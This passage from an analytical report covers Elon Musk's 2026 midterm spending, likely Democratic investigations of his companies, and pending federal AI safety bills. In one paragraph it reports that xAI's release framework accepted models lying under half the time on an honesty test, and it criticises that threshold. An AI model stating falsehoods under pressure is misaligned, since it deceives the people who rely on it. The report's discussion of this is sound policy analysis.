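| Beacon Research and Shaw & Co. (registered voters) | +3 | +6 |
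| Emerson College | +1 | +2 |
| InsiderAdvantage | +1 | −1 |
| ReconMR and Siena University | +6 | +4 |
| Texas Public Opinion Research | +6 | +4 |
| Texas Southern University | +2 | +2 |
| Univision and YouGov | +5 | +5 |
| University of Texas | +3 | +3 |
| YouGov Blue | +3 | +8 |
| **Average** | **+3.3** | **+3.7** |

The money transformed the advertising, but Talarico's average lead was almost the same after some of the heaviest spending in the history of Senate elections. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), in *Elon Musk is the donor behind Senate Republicans’ massive rescue mission*, wrote in October that the money had transformed the race.

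Flat polls don't prove the advertising failed. Talarico was advertising too, and the two campaigns may have canceled each other out. Paxton might have slipped further without the ads. The polls also underestimated Talarico's final margin by about nine points, a very large error. Comparing each pollster's results with its own earlier ones removes any constant bias, but would miss a late shift or a change in who turned out.

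Political scientists have better evidence from experiments in which campaigns contact some voters and leave similar voters alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such experiments, mostly on canvassing, phone calls and mail. Its best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already have a party by then, and a canvasser's visit seldom changes it.

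Television advertising works somewhat better. In 2006 Governor Rick Perry of Texas let Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw randomize when his early advertisements started in most of the state's media markets. Their study, *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), found that the advertisements moved opinion strongly toward Perry, but that the effect faded within a week or two. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, found that advertising affected results in elections from 2000 to 2018, mainly by persuading people rather than by getting supporters to vote. The effect was larger in races for Congress and state office than for president.

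These findings suggest that Musk's advertising could have had some effect, especially because so much of it ran near the end of the campaign. But advertising helps most when the opponent isn't running any, as in August, when Talarico advertised on television and Paxton did not. By October both sides were spending enormous sums to reach people who had already seen dozens of their advertisements, and another $10 million probably made little difference.

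Canvassing can raise turnout even when it changes few minds. *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (Gerber and Green, 2000) reports an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, in which a face-to-face visit raised turnout by nearly nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Few later campaigns have done as well. Paxton lost by about 1.2 million votes, so even at that rate America PAC would have needed more than 13 million conversations with Republican supporters to close the gap, in a state where fewer than 10 million people voted.

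The money therefore probably changed some votes, but it did not change who won the Texas Senate race. Advertising and canvassing could not plausibly have shifted the result by anything near the 12-point margin.

### The case for a backlash

Some commentators think Musk made things worse for his own side. Charlie Warzel wrote in *The Atlantic* that his spending "may even have hurt Republicans" (quoted in Political Wire's *$500 Million Bought Elon Nothing*, 2026). Ciara Torres-Spelliscy, a law professor at Stetson University, told Cameron (2026), in *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence*, that big spending can backfire because some voters are repulsed by billionaires who appear to be buying elections. She added that rich donors have a mixed record and helped to elect many of the people now in power.

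The idea that Musk's involvement could provoke a backlash dates from his defeat in Wisconsin in 2025. In *The Biggest Loser in Wisconsin*, Moynihan suggested that Musk's personal brand was so negative that it might more than offset his money and his support on X. Jacobin cited an Associated Press finding that the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by larger margins in places where Musk's PAC had been particularly active. That is consistent with a backlash, but the PAC did not choose those places at random. It may have concentrated on areas that were already moving toward Crawford, in which case her margins would have been larger there even if no one had cared about Musk.

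A backlash against Musk could hurt Paxton at the polls only if it reached people who might otherwise have supported him or stayed home. Musk was unpopular in 2025. An AP-NORC poll that April found that 33% of American adults had a favorable view of him, down from 41% in December 2024. But many of those who disliked him were Democrats, and a Democrat who was already going to vote for Talarico could hurt Paxton further only by donating or persuading a friend.

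The six-point gap between Paxton and other Texas Republicans resembles the four-point gap in Wisconsin. In both states, the candidate most closely tied to Musk did worse than others on his side. The two cases suggest that ties to Musk may hurt candidates, but Paxton also had an obvious handicap of his own. The Republican-controlled Texas House impeached him on corruption charges in 2023, although the state Senate acquitted him. In the spring of 2025, long before Musk gave any money to the race, the Senate Leadership Fund was already warning donors about the cost of electing Paxton.

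Early polls suggest that this handicap was fairly small at first. Eight surveys in 2026 tested Talarico against both Paxton and John Cornyn, the senator whom Paxton defeated in the primary. On average, Cornyn did less than one point better than Paxton. The gap seems to have widened by November, possibly because of resentment of Musk, Talarico's months of advertisements calling Paxton corrupt, or Talarico's own appeal. As the nominee, however, Cornyn might have lost some of the hard-line Republicans who preferred Paxton.

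The timing is evidence against a large backlash. Texans learned on October 12 how much Musk was giving, and his role dominated much of the campaign after that, but Talarico's lead did not jump. Between late September and the end of October, it rose from six points to seven in polls by the *New York Times* and Siena University. Over roughly the same weeks, it fell from six points to four in YouGov's polls, and in those of the Republican firm Trafalgar it fell from three points in early October to zero. Some of Talarico's supporters may have become more likely to vote without changing their answers to pollsters, and the polling error was large enough to allow for that. Musk probably did hurt Paxton with some voters, but the six-point gap does not measure how many.

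### Whether Republicans would have lost by more

Musk offered a more favorable interpretation at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit after the election, saying that "maybe it would have been much worse without that". That possibility is hard to disprove.

The argument has some force in the Texas Senate race. Without Musk's money, Paxton would have had much less advertising to counter Talarico's, and research on television advertising suggests that candidates lose votes when they are outadvertised. If the money narrowed the margin by three points, Paxton would have lost by 15 points without it instead of 12, and the makeup of the Senate would be the same. The narrower defeat would have mattered only if it helped other Republicans on the ballot.

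If Musk's money saved any Republican seats, they were probably in close House races, where a few thousand votes can decide the result. America PAC's canvassers could have brought out Republicans who also voted in those races, and his $30 million for the Congressional Leadership Fund may have helped there too. The 24 House seats that Republicans won in Texas are weak evidence that his money helped, because the new map explains most of them. A fair test would compare close districts where America PAC knocked on doors with similar districts where it did not.

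Musk's gifts also let the Senate Leadership Fund defend Kansas and South Carolina without abandoning Paxton in Texas. That was a sensible use of the money in September, when Republicans still hoped to hold all three states, but Democrats went on to win them all.

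## What a Democratic Congress can investigate

When Democrats take over congressional committees in January 2027, they will be able to order Musk to testify and SpaceX to hand over documents. They plan to investigate DOGE, SpaceX's federal contracts, enforcement cases that the Trump administration dropped, and limits on satellite service in Ukraine. Most of these investigations would involve xAI only because SpaceX owns it. Committees can publish what they find, but only the Justice Department can bring federal charges, and it answers to Trump until January 2029.

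### From a letter to a contempt vote

An investigation usually starts with letters. A preservation letter asks a person or company to keep documents that a committee may later demand. Other letters ask for documents or answers. Any member of Congress, including one in the minority, can send these letters, and recipients can ignore them without penalty. But destroying records to obstruct a congressional investigation is a crime, and a company that has received a preservation letter will struggle to explain why records are missing.

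The election gave Democrats the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone. Senate committees more often require a vote or the consent of the senior member of the other party. Staff often question a witness in private before the committee holds a public hearing.

Democrats on the House Oversight Committee tried to subpoena Musk in early 2025, but the motion failed along party lines, Good Morning America reported. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who had shown support for DOGE, abstained.

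If a witness defies a subpoena, the committee can recommend a charge of contempt of Congress. The full House or Senate can then refer the case to the US attorney in Washington by a simple majority vote. A conviction carries one to twelve months in jail. Either chamber can also sue to have a judge order the witness to comply.

### Where an investigation can stall

A committee needs a legislative purpose to investigate. The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel testimony because it needs information to make laws, and in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that it may not investigate people merely to expose them. This standard is easy to meet in practice. Congress pays for SpaceX's federal contracts, so it can plausibly say it needs to know how agencies awarded them.

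Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, cited Musk's political spending as a reason to investigate him, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'original sin' in crosshairs of looming Congressional investigation list* (2026), which relays a Politico article. "Elon Musk is on that list because it takes two to tango," Casar said. Musk's lawyers could quote Casar to argue that the inquiries punish Musk for political activity that the First Amendment protects. Courts seldom examine lawmakers' motives, so the argument probably would not defeat a subpoena for a satellite contract. It would have a better chance against a demand for records of his donations.

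Courts can also cause long delays. Musk generally could not sue a committee to block its subpoena, because the Constitution protects lawmakers from suits over their legislative work. To challenge it, he would have to refuse to comply and then defend himself when Congress tried to enforce it. In August 2019 the House sued to make Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, testify, but he did not do so until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A case against a businessman should be simpler than one against a president's lawyer, and a federal statute expressly lets the Senate sue private parties over subpoenas. But Trump could claim executive privilege over advice that Musk gave him while at DOGE, though that claim would be much weaker for SpaceX's business records. House subpoenas also expire with the Congress that issued them, in this case in January 2029.

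The largest obstacle is the Justice Department, which claims discretion over contempt referrals and has declined some. In *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (April 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter advised clients that Trump's department might be less likely to prosecute on a referral from a Democratic chair. It added that Democrats might turn to civil suits instead, as they did several times after winning the House in 2018. A witness who defies Congress still risks prosecution, because the government has five years to bring a contempt charge and a new president takes office in 2029.

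Trump could remove that risk with a pardon. *Trump vows to protect Musk, floats pre-emptive staff pardons* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a podcast interview published the day before the election, in which the host asked Trump about rumors that Democrats would investigate Musk or seize his assets. Trump replied, "It's talk. But if it is talk, we'll have to protect them." He also said that he would pardon his staff and others around him if he needed to. The campaign group Demand Progress claims in its petition *Subpoena Elon Musk and hold him accountable for DOGE!* that Trump promised to pardon Musk, but he makes no such promise in the remarks that Berkowitz quotes.

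A pardon would not end an investigation, and it could even help the committee get testimony. Witnesses may refuse to answer questions if the answers could incriminate them. A pardoned witness would have less reason to refuse because he would no longer face federal prosecution for the conduct the pardon covers, although he could still cite possible state charges.

### Who will lead the inquiries

Democrats started planning long before Musk made most of his donations. In March 2026, Axios' *Dems plan probes into companies, colleges that cooperated with Trump* reported early talks between House and Senate Democrats, including Senators Adam Schiff, Sheldon Whitehouse and Richard Blumenthal, about investigations in the next Congress. Before the election, Reuters reported that Musk's companies had come up as possible targets, along with Apple, Alphabet, Palantir and others, but that Democrats had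 no final list and had opened no formal investigations.

House Democrats had a practical reason to focus on companies. They expected the White House to resist oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Democrats prefer investigations into Trump-linked companies over immediate impeachment if elected*. A company has no executive privilege of its own and may prefer handing over documents to fighting Congress in public.

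By late October several senior Democrats had named Musk specifically. Four of them are likely to matter most:

| Committee | Democrat | Position on Musk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia, California | Has said he would lead investigations into Musk |
| House Science, which oversees NASA | Zoe Lofgren, California | Calls the number of conflicts of interest "astounding" |
| House Foreign Affairs | Gregory Meeks, New York | Wants "a full accounting" of the damage from DOGE |
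| Senate Foreign Relations | Chris Coons, Delaware | Has written of questions to ask "when I subpoena him" |

Garcia is in line to chair House Oversight, the committee with the widest remit, as NOTUS's *Democrats Vow ‘Day One’ Epstein Hearings if They Flip House* (2026) reported. His first priority there was the case of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lofgren and Meeks are the top Democrats on their committees. Coons is probably next in line at Foreign Relations, because its top Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, is leaving the Senate.

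Democrats will not have time to investigate everything. Representative Pramila Jayapal, discussing possible antimonopoly investigations with Semafor's Wu, suggested that they start with three companies instead of a hundred. Musk is likely to be on even a short list, because at least five House committees have an interest in him.

After the election, Musk said he was "not MAGA", meaning not part of Trump's movement. His statement did not change the Democrats' plans, according to a tabloid report, *Elon Musk 'Still Getting a Subpoena,' Top Dems Warn* (Spencer, 2026).

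### DOGE and the conflict-of-interest law

DOGE is the subject Democrats are most certain to investigate. Their investigations will focus on Musk's role in its firing of federal workers in 2025, according to Reuters' *Democrats plan probes of Musk, Miller, corporate America after midterm rout* (2026). Raw Story puts the number of jobs cut at about 250,000.

House Democrats have already asked for two narrower inquiries. Those on the Homeland Security Committee want Musk to testify under oath after the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that DOGE had overstated its savings. Those on Ways and Means, which oversees Social Security, want an investigation into the alleged theft of Social Security data, which could be more serious. Campaigners stepped up their demands for an investigation in June 2026, after revelations that DOGE employees at the Social Security Administration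 had shared sensitive personal data, according to a news story posted by Representative Larson's office, *Calls grow for Congress to investigate DOGE months after its shutdown* (2026).

House Oversight Democrats allege that DOGE forced its way into data across federal agencies and broke privacy and cybersecurity laws. They published these conclusions as findings, although as the minority they could not compel anyone at DOGE to testify. They can now subpoena records that would confirm or contradict those findings, such as access logs and staff messages requesting the data.

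Republicans mostly defended DOGE. James Comer, the Republican chairman of House Oversight, said during the 2025 subpoena fight that Musk had "trimmed the fat on X" and that the government could do the same. The Daily Wire reported that when Musk left Washington, Republican lawmakers praised his work and said they wanted to write the cuts into law. A White House official told Reuters before the election that the administration was "prepared to respond to oversight requests".

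For Musk personally, the most dangerous question is whether he took part in decisions that affected SpaceX. A criminal statute, section 208 of the federal criminal code, bars executive branch employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. A prosecutor has to prove several things:

- The person worked for the executive branch. Musk did, as a special government employee, a temporary post that the law covers.
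- He took part "personally and substantially". Giving advice or a recommendation can be enough.
- He did so in a "particular matter", such as a contract, a license or an enforcement case. Broad policies that affect many different interests generally do not count.
- He knew that he, or a company he owned or ran, had a financial interest in the matter.

The maximum penalty is one year in prison, or five if the violation was willful. Officials can waive the rule in some cases, so a committee would probably begin by asking whether Musk had a waiver.

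Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told NPR that Musk "would've committed a crime" if he had touched anything he knew would affect SpaceX. This is right for SpaceX's own contracts and licenses, but too broad if it includes every DOGE decision with some effect on the company. For example, a government-wide hiring freeze could slow SpaceX's regulators without being a particular matter.

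The public evidence so far shows many conflicts of interest but not the act that the law forbids. In April 2025 Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) wrote that Musk had done nothing to distance himself from his companies, including xAI. Public Citizen's *Elon Musk Has Conflict of Interest at Over 70% of DOGE's Targets* makes a similar point about the agencies DOGE targeted. In February 2025 The New York Times (2025) counted 100 contracts between Musk's companies and 17 federal agencies, but it found no evidence that he had directly ordered anyone to stop or stall an investigation into any of his companies.

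Musk has two possible defenses. One is that he stayed out of matters in which he had a conflict, as the White House said in early 2025 that he would. Emails and meeting records could show whether he did. The other is that he was only an adviser, with no authority to make government decisions himself, as the White House told a court. That defense is weak because this law covers advice.

Prosecutors have five years from the date of each act to bring charges. For anything Musk did at DOGE, that period will end between January and May 2030, a year or more after Trump leaves office. Unless Trump pardons him, prosecutors in a new administration could use evidence that committees collect in 2027 to charge him before then.

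### The contracts

NPR reported that Musk received at least $6.3 billion in government contracts during his four months at DOGE and at least $10 billion more since. Both figures come from Democracy Defenders Fund, a legal advocacy group that is campaigning for an ethics investigation of Musk. beSpacific's *Cut to Shreds*, a summary of the fund's report, also gives the first figure and specifies that it is the value of new deals for SpaceX.

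That figure counts announced deals, not what the government paid. Scripps News found just over $560 million in SpaceX contracts "since January", apparently January 2025, in public spending data. One award probably explains why the two counts differ so much. On April 4, 2025, the Space Force announced that it expected to give SpaceX 28 national security launches, worth about $5.9 billion over several years. A count of announced deals includes the whole sum at once, while spending records include each launch only when the government orders it.

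That award is poor evidence of favoritism. The Space Force began the competition under President Biden, and it gave United Launch Alliance $5.4 billion and Blue Origin about $2.4 billion in the same round. If SpaceX's award makes up most of the $6.3 billion, about $400 million remains for Musk's months at DOGE. Investigators would learn more from smaller decisions in which an agency changed course after DOGE arrived.

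The $10 billion deserves more attention because much of the work is new. SpaceX has won more than $8 billion in contracts for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defense shield, according to Novaknown's *Musk Lost a $458m Bet on the Congress* (2026). That was at least a third of the program's budget by the *Wall Street Journal*'s count in August. The contracts include $2.29 billion for a Space Force data network. Golden Dome could account for most of the $10 billion, depending on the cutoff date for the fund's count.

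The awards came after Musk had left the government, so the conflict-of-interest law would apply only if he had worked on the plans while at DOGE. Trump ordered the shield in January 2025, a week after taking office, and the Pentagon worked on its design while Musk was in the government. Committees can ask who drew up the requirements, whether Musk was involved and whether competitors had a fair chance.

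Some of SpaceX's success may reflect its record rather than political favoritism. Novaknown credits the company with 11 of 12 national security launches and all five crewed missions to the space station. Scripps News found that SpaceX had won more than $20 billion in federal contracts, many of them before Trump returned to office. Agencies that need a reliable rocket often have few alternatives.

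### Musk's 5 percent forecast

Musk responded to the threat on November 6, three days after the election, by claiming that in a year's time government contracts would make up less than 5% of SpaceX's revenue. "Happy to cancel any that the government doesn't want," he added, according to *Elon Musk's empire braces for Democratic crackdown* (Basu, 2026).

SpaceX's prospectus puts the share at about a fifth in 2025, or $3.7 billion out of $18.7 billion. It could fall below 5% in two ways:

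| If, a year from now, | the share falls below 5% only if |
| --- | --- |
| federal revenue stays at $3.7 billion | other revenue rises from $15 billion to more than $70 billion |
| other revenue doubles to $30 billion | federal revenue falls below $1.6 billion |

Musk's forecast requires other revenue to grow almost fivefold or federal revenue to fall, and neither looks likely on the 2025 figures. The AI segment might grow that fast, but it brought in only $3.2 billion in 2025. Federal revenue is more likely to rise than to fall, because SpaceX will start to collect on its Golden Dome and launch contracts. If federal revenue grew to $5 billion, the company would need total revenue of more than $100 billion to meet the forecast.

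Musk could make his forecast come true by giving up government contracts, but the rest of SpaceX already struggles to cover xAI's losses. He also risks little by offering to cancel them while the government depends on SpaceX to launch its satellites and astronauts. Federal revenue will probably become a smaller share of the business as Starlink and xAI grow, but much more slowly than he said.

### The eight dropped cases

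Novaknown reports that the Trump administration has dropped at least eight enforcement cases against Musk's companies. It attributes the count to *Trump’s Cascade of Canceled Corporate Enforcement Against Over 200 Corporations*, which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published on October 7, 2026. The group tracks federal investigations and lawsuits that were open against corporations when Biden left office.

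The group's earlier reports make eight dropped cases plausible. At the start of Trump's term, its list had eight cases or investigations involving Tesla and four involving SpaceX, more than for any other corporation, Common Dreams reported. Eight dropped cases would be two thirds of those twelve, or a smaller share if the count includes Musk's other companies. The Tesla figure is also eight, but it counts cases open in January 2025, not cases dropped. Many of the Musk cases were still undecided in August 2025, according to Gizmodo.

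At least two of the cases involved SpaceX:

- **Hiring.** In 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. Under Trump it asked to dismiss the case, as Public Citizen's *Corporate Clemency* noted.
- **Firings.** The National Labor Relations Board had accused SpaceX of illegally firing eight workers over an open letter that criticized Musk. It later dismissed the charges. In a letter about the dismissal, Senators Warren and Blumenthal recounted that the workers had asked SpaceX to separate itself from Musk's behavior and enforce its sexual harassment policies.

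In a third case, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Musk for waiting too long in 2022 to disclose his stake in Twitter, a delay that it estimated cost other shareholders at least $150 million. He settled for $1.5 million, 1% of that sum.

None of this proves that Musk got special treatment. By October the administration had canceled enforcement actions against 205 corporations, according to Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* (2026), and most of them had no connection to him. The administration might therefore have dropped these cases anyway. Public Citizen also cautioned in *Deleting Tech Enforcement* (2025) that an investigation does not mean a company broke the law.

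A committee could test for favoritism by asking the career lawyers on each case whether they had recommended dropping it and who overruled them. Musk had a lot to gain from dropped cases. In April 2025, Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations estimated that his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from federal enforcement pending before Trump took office. But the records of these decisions belong to the agencies, so Trump's appointees can resist handing them over in a way that SpaceX could not.

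### Who limited Starshield in Ukraine

The most advanced inquiry concerns Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments and armed forces. On November 13, 2026, senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) sent Musk a letter asking him to preserve records about restrictions on Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine.

According to the letter, restrictions between October 13 and 24 disrupted Ukrainian forces' communications, including those that steer interceptor drones against Russian missiles and drones. Limits on speed caused interceptors to lose their connection while chasing fast targets. Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in that period. The senators cite reports that American staff in Kyiv also had trouble reaching shelters during air raids. Congressional staff who were in Ukraine experienced the disruption too. Ukraine reported new disruptions along the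 entire front line on November 12, the day before the senators wrote.

Nobody has accepted responsibility. The letter lists three accounts:

- Musk said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decided on the limits.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that SpaceX could impose them on its own under its terms of service.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that decisions about Starlink access were up to SpaceX.

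Hegseth's and Musk's accounts could both be true. Hegseth described what SpaceX was allowed to do, while Musk described who had made the decision. SpaceX could have had the right to limit the service and still have limited it because the Pentagon asked. Rubio's statement is harder to reconcile with Musk's, though Rubio was talking about Starlink, the commercial service, and Musk about Starshield.

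This question could be easier to settle with documents than any other about Musk. The senators asked SpaceX to keep its contracts, network logs, instructions to engineers and the names of those who authorized each change. The request covers everything since September 1, 2026, including messages on personal phones and encrypted apps. It also covers what SpaceX told investors about who controlled the service, which could matter to securities regulators now that the company is publicly traded. The senators wrote that SpaceX had so far explained nothing, and they wanted written confirmation and answers by November 30.

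The letter also gives a legislative purpose, stating twice that the committee needs the information to decide whether to write new laws. It describes a problem that a law could fix: one executive may be able to switch off a service that the military and its allies rely on. A court would therefore find it hard to dismiss the inquiry as exposure for its own sake.

Republicans have less reason to resist this inquiry than the one into DOGE. Republican Senator Thom Tillis and Shaheen led an October 15 letter asking the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. That was more than two weeks before the election, so the investigation would probably have gone ahead in some form whoever had won. The Democratic victory means the committee can follow its letter with a subpoena.

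Some Democrats suspect a political motive. Representative Mike Levin pointed out that the restrictions came days after Trump eased sanctions on Russia. Lawmakers also want to know about Musk's reported contacts with Russian President Vladimir Putin, though the letter does not link those contacts to the restrictions.

### Which inquiries reach xAI

The Starshield, missile-defense and launch inquiries involve xAI only through its owner. They could cause SpaceX to lose contracts that help pay for xAI's data centers, and they will take up Musk's time. The two known SpaceX enforcement cases have even less to do with xAI, since they concern how SpaceX treated workers and applicants before the companies merged.

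Congress can investigate xAI directly through Grok's federal contracts. In July 2025 xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and federal agencies can now order Grok through the government's software catalog. The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same ceiling, which weakens any claim that xAI got special terms. But the award came less than a week after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and that September Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon how it chose xAI. A committee can subpoena the evaluations that compared Grok with its rivals.

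The money at stake is small. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would equal about 6% of the AI segment's 2025 revenue and 3% of its operating loss. Civilian agencies can each have Grok for 42 cents for 18 months under an offer the General Services Administration announced in September 2025. The offer expires in March 2027, two months after Democrats take over, so the government will have to decide whether to renew it under their oversight. Losing federal customers would hurt xAI's reputation with businesses more than its income.

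DOGE's use of AI could be more damaging. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing three unnamed people, that DOGE staff were using a customized version of Grok to analyze government data and had urged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it too. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product. If Musk had a hand in this while he worked for the government, it would raise the same conflict-of-interest question as a SpaceX contract, but with xAI benefiting. There could also be a privacy question if xAI kept any of the data, which would have given it an advantage over its competitors. Reuters did not establish what data the staff had fed into Grok. The groups that called for hearings in June 2026 demanded that they cover DOGE's use of AI as well as the Social Security data.

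Lawmakers have also asked SpaceX directly for records about the safety of its AI models. A committee can send SpaceX a single subpoena for contracts, safety tests and messages about Grok, and the company's lawyers will have to respond on behalf of both businesses.

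## Federal AI rules and demands for safety records

Democrats want independent experts to test the most capable AI models and developers to be liable for harm those models cause. Both rules would cover xAI and its rivals, and neither is likely to become law while Trump opposes it. The new majorities are better placed to stop bills that would help Musk's companies, such as one that would override state AI laws and one that would ease state limits on self-driving cars. Members of Congress had asked for xAI's safety records before the election but could not yet force SpaceX to hand them over.

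### What the main bills would require

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Effect on xAI | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Safety reports and outside assessment | In two House committees since July 2026 |
| Senate framework | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Proof of reasonable precautions on demand | In negotiation in September |
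| Liability bill | Trahan (D) | Legal responsibility for harm that Grok does | Planned for 2027 |
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A halt to advanced development | Announced in September |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts announced it on July 21, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the duties would grow with the size of the developer:

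- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, no later than its release. The report would cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks. Developers would also tell a federal under secretary about critical safety incidents.
- Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models that they use only inside the company.
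- Very large developers would face independent verification organizations, which are outside assessors that the under secretary licenses and oversees.

The bill would cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, so it would almost certainly cover xAI. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, about 11% of the AI segment's 2025 revenue. But the segment was losing roughly $28 million a day in early 2026, so xAI could absorb one such fine.

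xAI might worry more about who could impose the fines. State attorneys general could enforce the law alongside the Justice Department if they opted in. A Democratic attorney general could therefore act against xAI even if Trump's appointees would not.

The Senate proposal relies more heavily on the administration. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in mid-September, negotiators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Reuters story, adds that the secretary could send government examiners to test products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that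 the government could also stop a release. That would be a much stronger power than requiring an assessment, which alone would only add work to each new version of Grok. But Trump's commerce secretary would decide whether to block xAI's releases.

Trahan plans to go further in 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that her deputy chief of staff told Reuters she would push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law clarifying that companies can be responsible when AI systems act in harmful ways. Another draft, which a House Democrat released on October 7, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan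 for catastrophic risks the same day.

Liability could cost xAI more than testing would. Since 1996, federal law has protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but it is disputed whether this covers text and images that a company's own model produces. Grok generates images and X distributes them, so xAI has more to lose than a company that only sells a chatbot. A clear liability law would let victims, as well as states, sue.

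The most drastic proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). xAI, which makes Grok, and its rivals would have to stop developing more advanced models. The bill has little chance of passing, but it could make proposals on testing and liability look moderate.

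### How xAI's safety practice compares

xAI already has to do much of what the FRONTIER Act would require. The June draft that preceded the bill borrowed heavily from California and New York laws and from a similar Illinois bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical incidents. Of the three state measures, only the one in Illinois required audits by third parties. The biggest change for xAI would therefore be a national requirement to let outsiders check its work.

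xAI has published safety rules of its own. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 deals with two dangers: people misusing Grok, for example to make weapons, and humans losing control of it. To release a model under that framework, xAI required it to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. It also required the model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts pressure on models to state things they otherwise treat as false. An outside assessor might well ask why lying 49% of the time was acceptable.

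xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model, and posted one six weeks later. Under the FRONTIER Act, that delay could have cost the company up to $42 million.

The most specific public claim about xAI's safety staff comes from Devin Kim, a former employee who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok. Kim told the New York City Council in October that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees had worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim is in a dispute with the company, and his figure may leave out people who test models or remove illegal content, but staffing records could quickly confirm or disprove it. New Mexico's lawsuit over Grok's sexualized images also alleges that the company ignored warnings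 from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for not giving someone like Kim a way to report violations. The June draft would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting AI violations.

### From bill to law

The FRONTIER Act will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. From that day, Democratic committee chairs will choose which AI bills get hearings and votes, and the House can pass a bill by a simple majority.

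Passing a bill will be harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Democrats won seven Republican seats in November, including the one in Texas. If they lost none of their own, they will have at least 54 seats and would need up to six Republican votes. They might get them, since Republicans Thune and Cruz were negotiating AI rules in September, and Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the gravest threats without giving up America's lead.

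The bill then goes to Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax" and in late September signed an agreement on voluntary steps that largely lets companies police themselves, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He also said in September that the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With 54 Democrats in the Senate, that would require the votes of 13 Republican senators.

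Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill it has to pass every year, such as the defense bill. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. He vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for social media companies, and Congress overrode him. But the AI rules would need support from both parties to get into such a bill.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. That is plausible, since most voters in a Reuters poll published in October already wanted new AI rules. Without a crisis, Congress will most likely hold hearings in 2027 and introduce bills that do not become law. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top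 priority for congressional Democrats*, also expected stiff opposition from the administration.

Republicans mainly object that rules would slow American companies. The outgoing Congress concentrated on promoting AI and passed no restrictions. Companies could lose money if testing delayed new models or forced changes to how their products behave. Delays would hurt xAI more than Google or Meta, because xAI spends far more than it earns. But the industry is divided, and Anthropic and OpenAI have said that advanced AI needs regulation.

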